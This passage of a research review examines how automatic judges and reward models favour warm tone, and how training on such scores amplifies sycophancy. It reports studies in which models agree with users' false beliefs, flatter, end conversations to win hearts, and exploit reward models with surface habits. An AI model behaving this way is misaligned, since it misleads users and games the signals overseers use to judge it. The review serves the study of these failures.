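| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions, and every judge scored those sessions higher on partnership. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored the minimal sessions almost half a point higher overall, so a developer relying on either model's overall score would have chosen the counsellor that the experts liked less. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the two about equally overall.

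The judges' preference for a respectful tone may partly explain the result, but so may their preference for quick progress to a plan, which two compulsory reflections before each question would presumably slow down. The comparison had six sessions of each kind and didn't control for tone, so it can't separate these two explanations. The judges' attitude-based rubric may also have contributed.

### Moral advice from models and from an ethicist

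If tone affects people's ratings too, automatic scores could agree with those ratings and still be affected by tone. Several studies have asked people to rate moral advice without telling them that a model wrote some of it.

The best-known study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced.

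These ratings measure how good the advice seems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution in Scientific American because the column's questions are difficult. When the right answer is hard to check, readers may rely more on how an answer sounds.

#### With the style matched

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to rule out style as an explanation by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. GPT-4 then answered 20 other questions from the column, all published after its release. The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi.

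People who saw one piece of advice at a time rated GPT-4's as 0.11 points more useful on a seven-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw both pieces chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The share was 60% among the public, 56% among the experts and 51% among the students, but only the public's preference was statistically significant.

These two results are compatible. If ratings follow a bell curve, an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation produces a 57% win rate, and the separate ratings don't rule out an advantage of that size. A choice between two replies can reveal a preference that hardly shows in separate scores, as with the angry and fearful answers to mathematics questions.

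Matching the style didn't put Appiah ahead, so his manner of writing can't be the whole reason that people rate model advice so well. Matching may have narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from the two studies how much, because Meincke and colleagues used a different model from Dillion and colleagues and asked about usefulness rather than morality. One example also matches style only loosely, and GPT-4 may still have been warmer or clearer.

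Knowing who wrote the advice also affects which advice people prefer. In a second experiment with 642 people, 46.3% preferred the human's advice when they didn't know who had written it, and 53.2% preferred it when they knew. Among people who hadn't seen any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human.

#### Warmth, reasoning or wording

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that people also rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of students. The 286 participants compared ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. They rated GPT-4 higher on most qualities, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, but not on emotion or compassion, so warmth is an unlikely explanation for its higher ratings.

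Other features of the writing could still explain the higher ratings. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even after the researchers told the model to be brief. In the printed example, GPT-4 and a student both condemn a man's robbery of a passerby at gunpoint, but GPT-4 refers to "the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student writes more loosely about hurting an innocent man. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the higher ratings to style. That is consistent with the result on compassion, because writing can be formal and orderly without being warm.

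In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices from people and from much older OpenAI models. They showed no overall preference for agreeing with the people or the models.

### Why warm replies may score higher for other reasons

In comparisons of unedited replies, the warm ones may also give better advice, be longer or come from stronger models. These differences can cause large errors in estimates of how warmth affects scores.

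Suppose a strong model and a weak model each write 100 replies. The strong model writes 80 warm replies and 20 cold ones, and the weak model writes 20 warm and 80 cold. In this example, tone affects neither the automatic judge's scores nor the human ratings. The judge gives every reply from the strong model 8 points and every reply from the weak model 5, while the human raters give them 7 and 6.

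The judge's average for warm replies is then

(80 × 8 + 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 7.4

and its average for cold replies is

(20 × 8 + 80 × 5) ÷ 100 = 5.6

| | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average for warm replies | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Average for cold replies | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Apparent bonus for warmth | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Warmth appears to raise the judge's scores by 1.8 points, three times as much as it appears to raise people's ratings, although tone affects neither. Comparing the judge with people doesn't remove this error, because the quality of the advice affects the judge's scores and people's ratings by different amounts.

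Comparing warm and cold replies from the same model would correctly show no effect of warmth in this example, because each model's warm and cold replies have the same average score. In real data, a model's warm replies may still be longer or better than its cold ones, and researchers can adjust only for measured differences. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the weak model wrote most of the warm replies, in the same proportions, and the judge did add 1.8 points for warmth, the warm and cold averages would both be 7.4.

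*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares emails written by people and models playing a human resources officer handling awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office. GPT-4o decided whether each email succeeded. People's emails passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's were more varied and often curt.

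These results don't establish that GPT-4o rewards empathy. The models' emails were also longer than people's, and adjusting for length reduced their advantage, though it mostly remained. Emails by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o itself passed only 22% to 28% of the time, about as often as people's. If these models wrote in the usual formal and empathetic style, that style wasn't enough for an email to pass.

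Nguyen and colleagues also compared ten judges and found that weaker ones preferred more direct emails and stronger ones more tactful emails. By tact they mean the choice of what to say, so this doesn't show that stronger judges penalize bluntness more. For instance, weaker judges liked emails that reminded the employee of his higher salary, which the researchers considered passive-aggressive. Ratings of tact separated the weak judges from the strong ones better than ratings of politeness did. No human panel rated whether the emails would have worked, so it is unclear whether the stronger judges' preferences were closer to people's.

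## What happens when models are trained towards warmth

A judge that adds half a point for kindness does limited damage if researchers only use it to compare finished models. The effect can grow when developers train a model on its scores, because training applies this preference to many thousands of replies and changes what the model writes.

### How training magnifies a tone effect

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question, and a judge or reward model scores each one. The training algorithm makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, then repeats the cycle with new questions. The algorithm receives only the score, so it cannot separate the points a reply gained for correctness from those it gained for kindness.

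Training increases a quality faster when it adds more points to the score and already appears often in the model's replies. Many models can easily write a sympathetic sentence, but the right answer to a hard question may appear in only one reply in a hundred, so training has few correct replies to reinforce.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of such training is

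new share of a reply = old share × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1.

The table applies this formula to the question about the scraped car, with the same invented scores as before. The starting shares are also invented, on the assumption that the user obviously hopes to stay silent and that a warm model nearly always goes along with this.

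| Reply | Score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, right | 9.0 | 1% | 9% | 49% |
| Blunt, right | 6.5 | 60% | 46% | 20% |
| Warm, wrong | 7.0 | 35% | 44% | 31% |
| Blunt, wrong | 4.0 | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| **All warm replies** | | 36% | 54% | 80% |
| **All right replies** | | 61% | 55% | 69% |
| **Average score** | | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

At β = 1, the average score has risen, but the share of right advice has fallen from 61% to 55%, even though being right adds at least two points when the tone is the same. Nearly all of the starting model's right replies are blunt and nearly all of its wrong ones are warm, so the wrong replies score higher on average (6.7 points against 6.5). Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a bad behaviour more common whenever replies that show it have a higher average reward than replies that don't.

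In this example, stronger training brings the share of right advice back up, because the warm, right reply scores highest and eventually becomes the most common. But the model must already write some warm, right replies before training. If that 1% had been warm and wrong too, the share of right advice would have dropped from 60% to 38% at β = 2.

Shapira and colleagues study agreement with users' false beliefs, but their formula works for any feature of a reply. They also show that generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect, so a developer can have this problem without training the model. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common, and reward gaps shifted behaviour in every set-up. Reber and colleagues found that reward models tended to score positive wording above negative wording, so there may well be similar gaps for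 tone.

### Models fine-tuned on warm replies

The example depends on warm replies being wrong more often than blunt ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested something close to this in real models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The figures below come from the revised version unless otherwise stated.

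The researchers fine-tuned five models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The training data came from 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations with users. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with instructions to keep all the facts and add little length. The models then learned to imitate the rewrites.

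The experiment tests whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. Because no judge's score or reward model guided this training, the experiment doesn't test whether judges favour warmth, or what a model learns when they do.

The researchers asked the original and warm models 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They also added remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'.

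| Questions | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Average, nothing added | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| False belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for ordinary questions.

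Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models, but anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the effect wasn't due to emotional remarks in general. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

A sample reply in the 2025 version suggests how the warm style might cause errors. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model began, "I'm sorry for the mix-up earlier. You're absolutely right", although the printed question mentions no mix-up. It had apparently learned to give way to a user who hadn't objected. It then wrongly named John Swinney, who took over after Alex Salmond resigned.

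These are factual questions, not moral ones. But Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models wrongly affirmed users more often when giving personal advice, which is closer to the case of the scraped car.

#### The models trained to be cold

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations. (The 2025 version had this control for only the first two.) The cold replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They were always lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

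According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. This strengthens the comparison, as double rewriting does in RATE, because any fact lost in the first rewrite would be missing from both sets. However, the cold replies were also more concise, and GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training, so the two conditions differed in more than tone.

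Other checks make a general loss of ability unlikely. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and on a broad multiple-choice test, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the multiple-choice test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Telling three of the original models to be warm, without training them, produced smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

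#### An objection from October 2026

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused these declines. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on 15,870 conversations of the same kind. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another used warm versions of them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

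| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, so warmth did not cause most of the loss in these models. Old ChatGPT conversations may be poor training material for newer models.

This doesn't refute the result of the cold control, though. The two studies share only one model, Llama 8B. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train it to be cold, and it was also the one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so the training had more opportunity to do harm.

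The form of the questions matters too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words. A model that softens or agrees in conversation may still choose the right letter from a list. Shi and colleagues did use open answers for TriviaQA. On that test, Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower after warm training than after training on the original replies, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher. The exact-match scoring might also have marked down some correct but chatty answers.

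Their other experiment gives some support to the view they oppose. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts in two ways. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones where users pressed for agreement and warm ones for emotional support. Training on either version mostly preserved factual accuracy. But all three models did worse on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, when trained on the uniformly warm answers.

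| Model | Honest before training | After warm replies | After mixed tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

With 125 questions, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that uniform warmth reduces a model's willingness to disagree more than it reduces its knowledge. That would matter more for moral advice than for trivia, because many people who ask whether they were in the wrong hope to hear that they weren't. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some prompts had the reverse effect, making models less sycophantic but also colder.

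### Training on users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' ratings probably made things worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

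The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

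The episode fits the mechanism in the car example, with users' approval in place of a judge's score. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment removing one signal at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed.

Meta ran a more informative experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model, varying only the weight on this reward and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

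| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness reward | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, which a sentiment classifier confirmed. Length changed by no more than 2%, so it doesn't explain the extra hearts. The models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations early. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye. Users often leave a heart when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one.

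The heart reward was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals because users rarely like them. It responded to tone more reliably than to truth, which is the problem the car example illustrates. Because the three versions differed only in one weight, the experiment supports a causal conclusion that OpenAI's account can't. The loss in helpfulness is less certain, since it was measured by another reward model and not by people.

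### Rewards for counselling and empathy

Supportive conversation is the closest setting to moral advice in which researchers have trained models on a learned reward and studied the results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a counselling model based on Qwen3.5 35B. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between replies, so its biases can't have come from untrained raters.

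The reward kept rising over 200 training steps. The researchers also tested the model on MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another scores the counsellor from 1 to 6. That score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found a similar decline. Scores for ethical and professional conduct fell from 4.13 to 3.98, and scores for the relationship with the patient fell from 3.76 to 3.51. Scores on a scale that covers natural, unrepetitive language fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52.

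Baldo and colleagues had another model look for habits that the reward seemed to encourage, and it listed 20. By the end of training, over 90% of replies to new conversations showed at least one of these habits, and the average was more than four per reply. The share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Other habits included repeating the patient's words at length, asking several questions at once, explaining psychology nobody had asked about and giving too much reassurance.

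In one exchange, a man says his wife made him smile that day because they had ice cream after her dentist's appointment. The trained model calls this "a really lovely image", praises how he put it and asks what his wife was like "on that first date", though he hadn't mentioned one. The reply sounds attentive but misreads his two-sentence message.

Most of the 20 habits concern length, structure or stock phrases, and only a few involve warmth, so the experiment is better evidence that training exploits surface features in general than that it exploits warmth. When the researchers retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that favoured replies without these habits, the counselling model developed mostly different ones, and its MindEval score again rose and then fell. Penalising new habits as they appeared worked better, with a final score of about 3.8.

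For *Echo-N1*, a project to train an empathetic companion, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of more and less empathetic replies. The reward model picked the better reply 98% of the time on their test set, and 78% of the time when another model had written the replies. But when they trained a companion model on its scores, a surface feature, length, grew to the maximum permitted within a few steps, whatever the replies' content.

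The researchers trace this to the preferred replies in the training pairs, which were usually longer. A reward model can score very well on such a test partly by preferring length, because the test pairs share the pattern. Training then produces replies far longer than any in the test, where the pattern no longer holds. Rewarding a reply only for beating a good reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to 4,000 but didn't prevent it. A different reward model, which reasoned in words before choosing between the reply and a reference, gave steadier training, although its accuracy on the same test was lower at 93%. (Its test was also stricter, since it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders.)

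The same could happen with warmth if the morally better replies in a test set are usually also kinder. So high agreement with people on ordinary replies can't show that a score is safe to train on.

Training for empathy can also lead a model to take sides. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated user whose mood a program tracks. A model trained with RLVER, an earlier method that rewards improvements in such a user's mood, endorsed the user's hostile view of a conflict. This validated the immediate complaint but intensified the conflict, and the mood score fell to 10. The untrained model repeated general relationship advice, and the score ended at 45. This example was selected for a paper proposing a competing method, so it is weak evidence of how often RLVER fails. But endorsing the user's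 anger is a moral error as well as a failure to comfort.
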